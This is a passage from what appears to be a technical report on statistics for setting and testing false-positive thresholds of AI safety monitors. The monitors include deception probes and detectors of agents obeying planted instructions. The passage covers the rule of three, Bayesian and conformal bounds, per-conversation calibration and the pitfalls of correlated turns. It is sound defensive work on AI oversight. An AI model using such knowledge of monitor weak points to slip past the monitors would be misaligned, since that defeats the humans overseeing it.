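A Bayesian analysis can give a 95% probability that the FPR is below some value, which a confidence limit can't. It requires a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible FPR was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n benign items with no false positives, it gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and near 100% and gives a bound of about 1.92/n. With 1,000 such items, the bounds are 0.30% for the uniform prior and 0.19% for the Jeffreys prior.

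Both priors are supposed to be neutral, yet the Jeffreys bound is more than a third lower than the other. Winkler and colleagues show that a prior with still more weight at the extremes can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero. They also point out that these symmetric priors assign a 50% probability to rates above 50%, which is implausible for a rare side effect or a detector worth testing. The Jeffreys bound also shouldn't be quoted as a confidence limit, because a detector whose true FPR is just above 1.92/n produces no false positives in about 15% of tests, and the bound is then too low. Anyone who reports 1.9/n should name the prior.

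Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they chose one with an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk was below five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% bound dropped to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that the new agent would resemble the old one. This assumption may be reasonable for a team's own decisions, but a sceptical outsider has no reason to share it, and the rule of three doesn't require it.

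Their objection to the rule is stronger when the FPR is used in another calculation. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test had produced no positives in some 13,000 earlier babies. If its FPR was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. With the rule of three's upper limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance was 1.7%. Their own prior had an average FPR of 1 in 1,000, which the screening results lowered to 1 in 14,000, giving a chance of 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

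Assuming the upper limit for the FPR is cautious for someone worried about too many false alarms, but incautious for a reviewer deciding whether to dismiss an alarm, because it makes every alarm look less credible. A precision estimate should use the best estimate of the FPR, along with the lower and upper limits to show how much the uncertainty could affect the result.

### Planning a test that a good detector can pass

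The zero-alarm sample sizes are minimums, and a plan built on them usually fails. Suppose the target FPR is 0.1% and the detector's true FPR is 0.05%. On 2,995 benign responses, the detector will raise about 1.5 false alarms on average. It will raise none only 22% of the time, so it will fail the test nearly four times out of five, even though its true FPR is half the target.

A larger test can allow some false alarms. For each number allowed, the table below gives the number of benign samples needed to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1%, based on the Poisson limits. It also gives the chance that a detector passes the test.

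| False alarms allowed | Benign items needed | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

A detector with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% passes about 5% of the time in every row. A detector with half the target FPR needs about 19,400 items, with 12 alarms allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing. That is more than six times the zero-alarm figure. If the true FPR is 0.08%, the requirement rises to roughly 140,000 items. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of trained control policies, finds the same pattern, with the number of trials needed growing rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the limit. Raising the threshold before the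 test can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, though it lowers recall somewhat.

The smallest adequate sample depends on the detector's likely FPR. If the true FPR is a tenth of the target, testing 4,740 items with one alarm allowed gives a 92% chance of success, so collecting 17,000 would be wasteful. A rough estimate of the FPR from earlier data is enough to choose a row, but the choice has to come before the test because the 5% in the calculation applies only to a single test of a fixed size.

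*CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by starting small and adding trials only while the early results leave some hope of passing. This is sensible, but the ordinary limits don't account for it. If a team starts with 2,995 responses and, after a failure, collects enough to reach the next row of the table, a detector whose true FPR is exactly 0.1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing at some point with one extension and 9.4% with two, rather than 5%. Some statistical limits remain valid however often the team looks at the data and whenever it stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses these limits and reports that they increase the number of runs needed at its extreme target by only a small factor.

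### Measuring the rate

Passing a test shows that the FPR is below a limit, but not how far below. That matters to anyone deciding how many reviewers to hire, since an FPR of 0.02% means a fifth as many false alarms as 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts in which the model gives no harmful answers. This would happen 59% of the time if the true rate of harmful answers were 0.1%, and 77% of the time if it were 0.05%, so the result barely favours the lower rate. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a small test that produces none is a poor guide to how low the FPR is.

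The number of alarms determines the precision of an estimate, almost regardless of how many items were tested. A count that averages k varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative error shrinks as 1/√k. With an average of 30 alarms, the standard deviation is about 5.5, or 18%. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations, or within 30% of the average.

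The Rule of 30 comes from biometric testing, where engineers measure how often a device mistakes one person's fingerprint or face for another's. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) attributes it to Doddington. Under this rule, a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials put the true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. At the same confidence, getting within 50% takes 11 errors, and getting within 10% takes about 260.

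To apply the Rule of 30, a tester should set the number of trials in advance by dividing 30 by the expected error rate, which gives 3,000 trials for a rate of 1% and 30,000 for 0.1%. Iyer warns against testing until 30 errors turn up, because the length of the test is then unpredictable. Mansfield and Wayman caution that both the rule of three and the Rule of 30 give too few trials when one person supplies several of them. The same problem arises in testing monitors when one conversation supplies several responses.

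Berlin uses a similar rule at 95% confidence. To measure an FPR of p within a relative margin r, a test needs about n = 4/(r²p) benign items. This gives:

| True FPR | Items for ±50% | Items for ±25% | Items for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 40 million |

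Measuring a rate to within half its value, the loosest column in the table, takes enough items to expect 16 alarms. The smallest test that could bound the rate, one that produces no alarms, needs only enough items to expect about three at that rate, so the measurement takes more than five times as many.

Showing that one detector has a lower FPR than another takes more samples than bounding either rate. Kaur considers the equivalent problem for two models, one that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,679 prompts per model, while 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to bound a single rate at 1%. That calculation assumes a separate sample for each model. Two detectors can score the same benign responses, which should reduce the number needed if they tend to raise false alarms on the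 same ones.

### A million benign files

Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, used the binomial distribution to calculate how many files a tester needs to evaluate a malware detector. They required an estimate within 50% of the true rate, with 95% confidence. For FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%, which they considered typical, they estimated that a tester needs about a million benign files.

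A single figure for that whole range is misleading because lower FPRs take more files to measure. By the rule in Berlin's later paper, the same precision takes 16,000 benign files at an FPR of 0.1%, 160,000 at 0.01% and 1.6 million at 0.001%, so a million is the right order of magnitude only near 0.001%. Showing that the rate is below a limit can take fewer files than measuring it. A detector that raises no alarms on 300,000 benign files already supports an FPR below 0.001%.

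Berlin and Saxe also noticed that small tests tend to make a detector look better than it is. The observed rate is correct on average, but for rare errors the average combines many results that are too low with a few that are much too high. Suppose the true FPR is 0.001% and the test has 10,000 files. About 90% of such tests will record no false positives, and nearly all the rest will record one, for an observed rate of 0.01%, ten times the true rate. Berlin and Saxe compared a smaller validation set with one of 1.3 million files and found that the smaller set made their own detector look better at low FPRs. One comparison is weak evidence, because a single small sample could have given a rate that was too high or too low, but the binomial calculation doesn't depend on it. A tester who finds no false positives in 10,000 clean files should report an upper limit of 0.03% rather than an FPR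 of zero.

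## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Testing a finished threshold requires a second sample of benign responses. If a team instead chooses the threshold by rank, it can get an upper limit on the false-positive rate (FPR) from the calibration set alone. This threshold is higher than the plain percentile, so recall is lower.

### How far a percentile can miss

Suppose a team scores n independent benign responses and sets the threshold at the r-th largest score, so that r − 1 responses score above it. If the scores are continuous, so that no two responses tie, we can calculate exactly how the threshold's true FPR over the whole benign population varies from sample to sample, even though nobody can observe that FPR.

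To do this, replace each score with its tail share, the fraction of the benign population that scores higher. A randomly drawn response is as likely to come from the top 1% of the population as from any other 1%, so tail shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest tail share, and this tail share is the threshold's FPR. It is at most p exactly when at least r of the n responses come from the top p of the population. Therefore

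P(FPR ≤ p) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from r to n

This is the Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) uses it to tune fault detectors for industrial control systems. In terms of the FPR, the paper's formulas give a mean of r/(n + 1) and a variance of r(n − r + 1)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 1,000 responses, the 99th percentile that Python's NumPy library computes by default is almost exactly the eleventh-largest score. The true FPR then follows a Beta(11, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1.1%. It lies between about 0.55% and 1.8% in 95% of samples, and exceeds 1% in 58% of samples. With only 100 responses, the threshold is roughly the second-largest score, and the 95% range widens to 0.24% to 5.4%. With 10,000 responses, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

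Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, measured this kind of spread for a detector that looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern added to a model's answers about images. Unwatermarked answers served as the benign responses. From 1,000 of these, they drew 200 at random, set a threshold for a nominal FPR of 5%, and measured the FPR on the other 800. Over 20 random splits, the measured FPR averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. Recall averaged 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

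Chance alone would produce nearly this much variation. Samaraweera and Shekhar call it drift, but the calibration and test answers came from the same pool, so nothing had changed between them. With 200 calibration scores, the Beta distribution gives the true FPR a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and measuring it on 800 answers raises the total standard deviation to about 1.7 points. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes the same combination of errors in another setting as a binomial count whose underlying rate follows a Beta distribution. A team that calibrates on 200 responses should therefore expect an error of this size even if its traffic never changes.

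### A rank that meets the limit in 95% of samples

To be confident that the FPR is at most 1%, the team has to choose a higher-ranked score as the threshold. The table shows the Beta distribution's results for several ranks in a calibration set of 1,000 scores. The true FPR is below the upper bound in 95% of samples.

| Threshold set at | Benign scores above it | Average true FPR | 95% upper bound | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
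|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 0 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.004% |
| 5th-largest | 4 | 0.50% | 0.91% | 2.9% |
| 6th-largest | 5 | 0.60% | 1.05% | 6.6% |
| 10th-largest | 9 | 1.00% | 1.57% | 46% |
| 11th-largest | 10 | 1.10% | 1.69% | 58% |

The fifth-largest score is the lowest threshold that meets the 1% limit with 95% confidence. Its average FPR is 0.5%, half the limit, which leaves a margin in case the calibration scores happen to be unusually low. Larger calibration sets need less margin. With 10,000 responses, the 84th-largest score meets the same requirement, and its average FPR is 0.84%.

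Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned this calculation into a general procedure. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a fixed limit and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. For a monitor, this means limiting the FPR and then seeking the highest recall. They call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that returns a score:

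1. Choose α, the highest acceptable FPR, and δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Both are 5% by default.
2. Split the benign examples at random into two equal halves.
3. Train the classifier on one half, together with the examples of the behaviour it should detect.
4. Score the other half, which has n examples, and sort the scores.
5. For each rank r, compute the chance that a threshold at the r-th largest score has a true FPR above α. This is v(r) = Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to r − 1.
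6. Find the largest r for which v(r) is at most δ, and raise an alarm on any score strictly above the r-th largest.

A team can repeat the procedure over several random splits and combine the resulting classifiers by voting. In simulations this controlled the FPR and reduced missed cases, but the proof covers only a single split. If the benign responses were not used in training, the team can skip the split and calibrate on all of them. Cooney and colleagues could do this with Alpaca, since they trained their copy of the 2025 probe on other texts.

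Tong and colleagues also simulated the usual practice. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, about half of them benign, and chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign scores exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because the classifier in this simulation needed no training, and averaging the FPR over five equal parts of the data gives the same rate as the whole sample. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% of the thresholds kept the true FPR within 5%.

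### Why the minimum is the same as for a clean test

The highest threshold the umbrella algorithm can choose is the largest calibration score. With r = 1, the formula in step 5 has a single term, (1 − α)^n, and this has to be at most δ. The calibration set therefore needs

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

For a 95% guarantee, this is 59 benign scores when α is 5%, 29 when it is 10%, and 299 when it is 1%. With α at 5% and 90% confidence, it is 45. (Tong and colleagues print the figures of 29 and 45 the wrong way round.)

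These are the sample sizes that a frozen detector must get through without an alarm, and the rule of three approximates them. A team needs no more data when it also uses the sample to choose the threshold. This may seem odd, because a detector whose threshold is the largest score in the sample is certain to raise no alarms on that sample.

The guarantee depends on the probability that the chosen threshold is too low. Let t be the ideal threshold, the score that exactly 1% of the benign population exceeds. The chosen threshold has an FPR above 1% only if it is below t. Since it is the largest of the n scores, all n must then be below t, which happens with probability 0.99^n. A detector with its threshold fixed at t has the same probability of raising no alarms on n new benign responses, because both events require that none of the n responses comes from the top 1% of the population.

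The same argument works for lower ranks. With a threshold at the r-th largest score, the upper bound on the false-positive rate equals the Clopper-Pearson limit for r − 1 alarms in a test of n items, so the team can use the same tables or software. However, the team must fix r, or the rule that determines r, before it looks at the scores. The r − 1 alarms on the calibration set don't measure how good the detector is, since any detector would produce the same number with a threshold at that rank.

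### Calibration sets of 69, 372, 100 and 23

Gao used the same calculation to set thresholds for four activation monitors, with 95% confidence and false-positive rate limits of 5% and 10%. Gao calibrated on cases where the event the monitor should predict didn't happen. The table gives the rank of the chosen score, counted from the largest, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate at that threshold.

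| What the monitor predicts | Calibration cases | Threshold for a 5% limit | Threshold for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | largest (4.25%) | 3rd-largest (8.84%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 12th-largest (4.85%) | 28th-largest (9.87%) |
| An agent obeying planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | 2nd-largest (4.66%) | 5th-largest (8.92%) |
| Failed web tasks | 23 | none | none |

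A set of 23 scores is too small to meet either limit. Setting the threshold at the largest score gives an upper bound of 12.2% on the FPR, which is the smallest possible for any threshold within the range of the data. Gao therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. A test of such a monitor will show an FPR of zero however well the probe works, and Gao reports the result as an abstention.

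A team short of data can instead assume a shape for the distribution of benign scores. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) consider a lung-cancer data set with only 31 patients of the type they want to protect from misdiagnosis. The umbrella algorithm needs 59 for calibration alone. They assume that the measurements in each class follow bell curves with the same spread, and calculate the threshold from the fitted curves. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee depends on the assumption. Relying on that assumption would be risky for a deception probe, because false alarms come from the highest benign scores, where a bell curve may fit badly and a small sample has few scores to reveal the poor fit.

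A threshold with a guarantee can lower recall, as it did for the refusal monitor. With an ordinary threshold set for a nominal FPR of 10%, the monitor had a recall of 81.3% and a realised FPR of 11.4%. The threshold with the guarantee lowered the FPR to 8.7% and recall to 77.8%. Losing 3.5 percentage points of recall seems reasonable when the ordinary threshold's FPR exceeds the limit.

These bounds account for random sampling error in the calibration set, but not for a change in the population. AgentDojo's realised FPR at its 10% limit was 18.7%, far above its upper bound of 8.92%.

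### Conformal thresholds and the average rate

Many detectors use a threshold from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to attach error guarantees to a model's output. The usual rule sorts the n benign scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the one with rank

k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − α))

where ceil means rounding up to a whole number. It guarantees an FPR of at most α on average over calibration sets.

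The proof uses only symmetry. If the scores of the n calibration responses and one new benign response are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds the r-th largest calibration score exactly when it is among the r largest of all n + 1 scores, which has probability r/(n + 1). The rule uses the largest r for which this probability is at most α. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and Gao points out that it isn't enough for the 95% guarantee.

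*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) uses the conformal rule to set a threshold for detecting groups of automated clients that jointly map out a web service while each sends only harmless-looking requests. The calibration set contains the highest score from each of 299 benign request streams, and the target FPR is 1%. The rule gives k = 297, so the threshold is the third-largest of these scores. The threshold's true FPR averages exactly 1% over possible calibration sets, but it exceeds 1% in 42% of them, and its 95% upper bound is 2.1%.

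With 299 streams, Tavakkoli and colleagues had just enough data to guarantee an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence, but they would have had to set the threshold at the largest score, which gives an average FPR of 0.33%. Their test couldn't show whether the FPRs of the thresholds they chose were above or below 1%. One detector raised two false alarms in 160 benign runs, an FPR of 1.25%. They say that the calibration doesn't establish a 1% FPR in production.

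*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to explain the difference between the two guarantees. The conformal guarantee fixes the distribution's mean, while the tail determines how often a team gets a bad calibration set. A larger set makes large errors rarer, a result that *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits to Vovk (2012). However, it reduces the typical size of an excess over the target much more than the chance of one. Even with 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the tenth-largest score, and the resulting false-positive rate has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%.

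The average is a sensible target for an operator with hundreds of separately calibrated detectors, since the high and low rates largely cancel out in the total number of alarms. A team that calibrates one detector and runs it for a year gets only one draw from the distribution of rates, so it has more reason to want the 95% guarantee. The conformal rule needs less data, with 99 scores for a 1% target instead of the 299 needed for the guarantee. At a 5% limit, it would have given a threshold even for Gao's 23 web tasks. That threshold would have been the largest score, with a 31% chance that the true FPR was above 5%.

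A sound conformal threshold can give a realised rate slightly above the target by chance. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) use inconsistencies between a classifier's layers to detect images altered to fool it. They calibrated on 5,000 benign images for a nominal FPR of 5% and measured 5.58% on another 5,000. Their 95% interval for this rate, 4.98% to 6.25%, only just includes the target, but it accounts only for chance variation in the test images. With chance variation in the calibration images included as well, a rate at least this high would occur about 9% of the time.

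### Limiting the rate from both sides

A threshold can meet an upper limit on the FPR by being so high that it detects nothing. Umsonst and colleagues therefore want the true FPR to be within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − ρ, which also prevents the threshold from being needlessly high.

They compare three ways to find the required number of independent benign scores. For a target of 5%, a margin of one percentage point either way and 95% confidence, their formulas give:

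- 18,460 scores with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the FPR at every possible threshold at once
- 4,239 with the Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the Beta distribution
- 2,180 with a close approximation to the Beta distribution's own quantiles

The last is the obvious choice for a threshold at a fixed rank. By the same formula, keeping a nominal 1% rate between 0.5% and 1.5% requires 2,300 scores. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality is useful for choosing a threshold after looking at the sorted scores, perhaps to put it in a wide gap. But with 1,000 scores its margin is 4.3 percentage points either way, which is too wide for a 1% target.

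Umsonst and colleagues checked the figure of 2,180 by setting 1,000 thresholds on simulated scores and testing each on a million new ones. With independent scores, the FPR fell outside 4% to 6% for 4.2% of thresholds under one distribution and 2.4% under another with a much heavier tail, both within the permitted 5%. The failure rate rose to 34.1% when they used scores from a detector that keeps a running total, so that each score depends on the one before. This is because 2,180 correlated scores contain much less information than 2,180 independent ones.

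They suggest collecting more scores than necessary and calibrating on a random selection of them. They tried this on a laboratory device with two heaters held at 40 °C. One run of a little over four hours gave about 13,600 scores. With thresholds set on 2,180 randomly chosen scores, only 4.64% of the measured rates fell outside the range. However, they measured these rates on the remaining scores from the same run. Random selection avoids using many neighbouring scores, but it can't show how much the rate would vary from one run to another. Similarly, choosing random tokens from ten conversations wouldn't show how a monitor behaves on an eleventh.

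### Tied scores

The Beta distribution is exact only for scores without ties. Ties are common when a language model grades responses from 0 to 10. Suppose that, of 1,000 benign responses, five get a 10, thirty get a 9 and the rest score lower. The eleventh-largest score is then 9. A detector that raises an alarm only above 9 flags five responses (0.5%), while one that also raises an alarm at 9 flags 35 (3.5%).

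Gao shows that the upper bound still holds with ties if only scores strictly above the threshold raise an alarm. Ties can then only lower the true FPR relative to the Beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent result for conformal thresholds. Gao's earlier code also raised an alarm when a score equalled the threshold. Correcting this after the test changed none of the results, because no test score equalled a threshold.

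When scores are tied, a threshold can meet the guarantee and still never raise an alarm. In the grading example, guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires setting the threshold at the fifth-largest score, which is 10, the highest possible score. To raise an alarm on a 10, the team would have to use the sixth-largest score, but its upper bound is 1.05%, just over the limit. The team could collect more benign responses or use a finer scale. It could also add a tiny random number to every score, in calibration and in use. This breaks the ties and makes the Beta distribution exact again, but two responses with the same grade may then be treated differently.

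### Keeping fitting and calibration apart

The guarantee also requires that the calibration responses were not used to build the detector. A probe is trained to give low scores to the benign examples in its training set, and new benign responses tend to score a little higher. A threshold set on the training examples would therefore be too low.

Steps other than training the probe may also need their own data. Yun and colleagues combine two scores. They use one benign set to train the underlying networks, another to put the scores on a common scale, and a third to set the threshold. If they had reused the third set for scaling, the calibration scores would have influenced the scale on which they were measured.

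Even a careful split can leave the same request on both sides if the data contains duplicates. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the refusal test also appeared in the published training set, including 52 in the calibration sample. On the 762 new requests, the realised FPR at the 10% setting was 6.4%, compared with 8.7% on all 969. The overlap didn't make the monitor look better in this case, but that was only clear after checking.

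### When several probes compete

A guarantee for one probe doesn't hold for the best of many. Suppose a team trains a probe on each of the 62 layers of Kumar's largest model, sets each threshold at the fifth-largest of the same 1,000 benign scores, and deploys the probe with the highest recall. Each threshold has a 2.9% chance of a true FPR above 1%. If the probes were independent, the chance that at least one of the 62 exceeded that limit would be 84%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to agree, so the actual chance is probably lower. But choosing by recall favours the probes that exceed the limit, because a threshold that is too low also raises recall.

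The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of probes. All the limits then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the team can choose any probe for any reason. With 62 probes, each probe's false-positive rate may have only a 0.08% chance of exceeding 1%, so the threshold becomes the second-largest of the 1,000 scores. The minimum sample size rises only from 299 to 709 because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

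The team could instead choose the probe on one set of responses and calibrate it on another, which requires no correction. If it splits the 1,000 benign responses in half, it can set the threshold at the second-largest of 500 scores, which gives an average FPR of 0.40%. With the correction and all 1,000 responses, the average FPR is 0.20%. Splitting therefore gives a lower threshold here and probably better recall, but leaves only half the benign data for choosing the probe.

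When detectors run side by side, as Zhang and colleagues' three probes do, their false alarms add up. The team can combine the scores into one, for example by putting them on a common scale and taking the highest, and set a single threshold on the result. The guarantee then covers the total number of false alarms and needs no correction for the number of probes.

Repeated calibration also increases the chance of exceeding the false-positive limit. If a team draws a new calibration set every month and each threshold has a 5% chance (δ) of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 46%. Gao notes that the ordinary bound doesn't cover such a series, or every subgroup of the traffic at once. To keep within the limit all year with 95% confidence, the team can divide δ by twelve. For a 1% limit, this raises the minimum calibration set from 299 responses to 546 each month.

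## Counting alarms per token, response, conversation or task

A false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% is ambiguous unless we specify the alarm unit, which is the item that counts as one false alarm when it is wrongly flagged. A monitor that scores every turn of a conversation could raise false alarms on 1% of benign turns or on 1% of benign conversations, and these two rates need different thresholds. On the service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, an FPR of 0.01% per conversation produces about 100 false alarms a day. If each conversation has ten turns, an FPR of 0.01% per turn produces about 1,000. The 2025 deception-probe code had a similar problem because it set its threshold using token scores but applied it to response averages.

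### How false alarms add up

Suppose a benign task gives a monitor n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p. If the chances are independent, the task gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so

FPR per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| FPR per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
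| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the FPR at 1% for a 20-step task, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. Take 100 benign conversations of ten turns each, and a threshold that flags 50 of the 1,000 turns, or 5%. If every flagged turn is in a different conversation, 50 conversations raise an alarm. If the flagged turns fill five whole conversations, only five do. Independent alarms would affect about 40. For any pattern of dependence,

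p ≤ FPR per conversation ≤ min(1, np)

The lower bound holds because an alarm on any turn is also an alarm on the conversation. The upper bound holds because adding the per-turn chances counts a conversation with two alarms twice, so the sum can't be too low. Gao notes that both extremes are possible, so even knowing the per-turn rate exactly doesn't determine the per-conversation rate. The upper bound implies that a per-turn rate of at most α/n keeps the per-conversation rate at or below α. When alarms cluster, this rule sets the threshold higher than necessary, which lowers recall.

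The same bounds help when a published figure uses the wrong unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users would care about the rate per response, since responses are what they receive. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

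Long items are also more likely than short ones to raise a false alarm. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to find errors in step-by-step solutions to physics problems. In one version of the test, the model saw a solution one step at a time, and a flag on any step counted as a flag on the whole solution. They reported these results separately from the main comparison, partly because the FPR in this version grows with the number of steps.

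Length can also make a detector look better than it is. In the tests of robot monitors in *RESCUE* (2026), all 262 failures were runs that reached the limit of 220 steps. A score based on the number of steps since the robot last made progress had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but 0.637 with a control for how much of each run the monitor had seen. Most of the apparent skill came from failed runs being long.

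### Calibrating on the highest score in each unit

An operator who wants to limit false alarms per conversation can set the threshold on conversations directly:

1. Collect complete benign conversations.
2. Score every turn, exactly as the monitor will in use.
3. Keep only the highest score from each conversation.
4. Sort these maxima and choose a threshold by rank, as for single responses.

A conversation raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The per-conversation FPR is therefore the share of benign conversations whose highest score exceeds the threshold, no matter how strongly the turns depend on each other. The guarantees for thresholds chosen by rank also apply to these highest scores if the conversations are independent of one another.

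Taking one maximum per conversation makes the sample much smaller. The 1,000 turns in the example give only 100 maxima. Even with the threshold set at the largest of them, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate per conversation is 2.95%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 conversations, however many turns each one has. In Gao's AgentDojo calibration set, 670 scored attempts came from 103 cases and produced only 100 benign maxima.

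As with maximum token scores, a threshold calibrated on short conversations will flag too many long ones. The operator could draw a control set with the same mix of lengths as real traffic. This would control the average false-positive rate, but the threshold would still flag long conversations more often than short ones. Separate thresholds for short and long conversations would avoid this, but each would need its own 299 conversations for a 1% guarantee.

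### Correlated turns and the design effect

Sometimes the per-turn rate is the relevant one, for example when each alarm sends a single turn to a reviewer. All 1,000 turns then provide evidence, but they provide less than 1,000 independent turns would. Turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and a style, so a feature that causes a false alarm on one turn may well cause false alarms on others.

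We can calculate the loss from the variance of the number of alarms. Count each turn as 1 if it raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the variance of that value. If any two turns in a conversation have correlation ρ, the number of alarms among its m turns has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the turns were independent, the variance would be mv, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This factor is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The effective sample size is the number of turns divided by the design effect.

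For ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 turns carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. If none raises an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the per-turn FPR is about 1.6%, compared with the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for 1,000 independent turns.

The figure of 1.6% is only an approximation. As Kaur explains, the design effect describes variance, and the exact binomial limit requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial. In this model each conversation has its own alarm rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and its turns raise alarms independently at that rate. For 1,000 clean turns in 100 conversations, the results are:

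| Assumption about turns in the same conversation | 95% upper limit on the per-turn FPR |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5, beta-binomial model | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5, design effect | 1.6% |
| None | 2.95% |

The last row follows from the bounds above. With 100 independent conversations and no alarms, the per-conversation FPR is at most 2.95% with 95% confidence, and the per-turn FPR can't be higher than that. Someone without a good estimate of the correlation can quote this limit.

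A test with no alarms can't be used to estimate ρ, which describes how alarms cluster. The correlation between scores is a poor substitute. If two turns' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, their alarms at a 1% FPR have a correlation of only about 0.12. The tester could lower the threshold until some benign turns raise alarms and measure ρ there, but ρ may differ at the real threshold.

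Outputs from the same prompt can be correlated enough to make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of outputs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, used 2,400 outputs, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, giving a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. Adding more outputs for the same prompts would have helped little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of outputs from one prompt provides less information than four independent ones.

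For a monitor's FPR, the tester should estimate ρ from benign conversations alone. If the sample also contains deceptive conversations, their turns will raise more alarms than benign turns, and this difference will look like correlation within conversations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same mistake with repeated judgements by language models. Two models' judgements seemed much more correlated than the other models' when correct and incorrect answers were pooled, but the difference disappeared when the correlation was calculated separately for each kind of answer.

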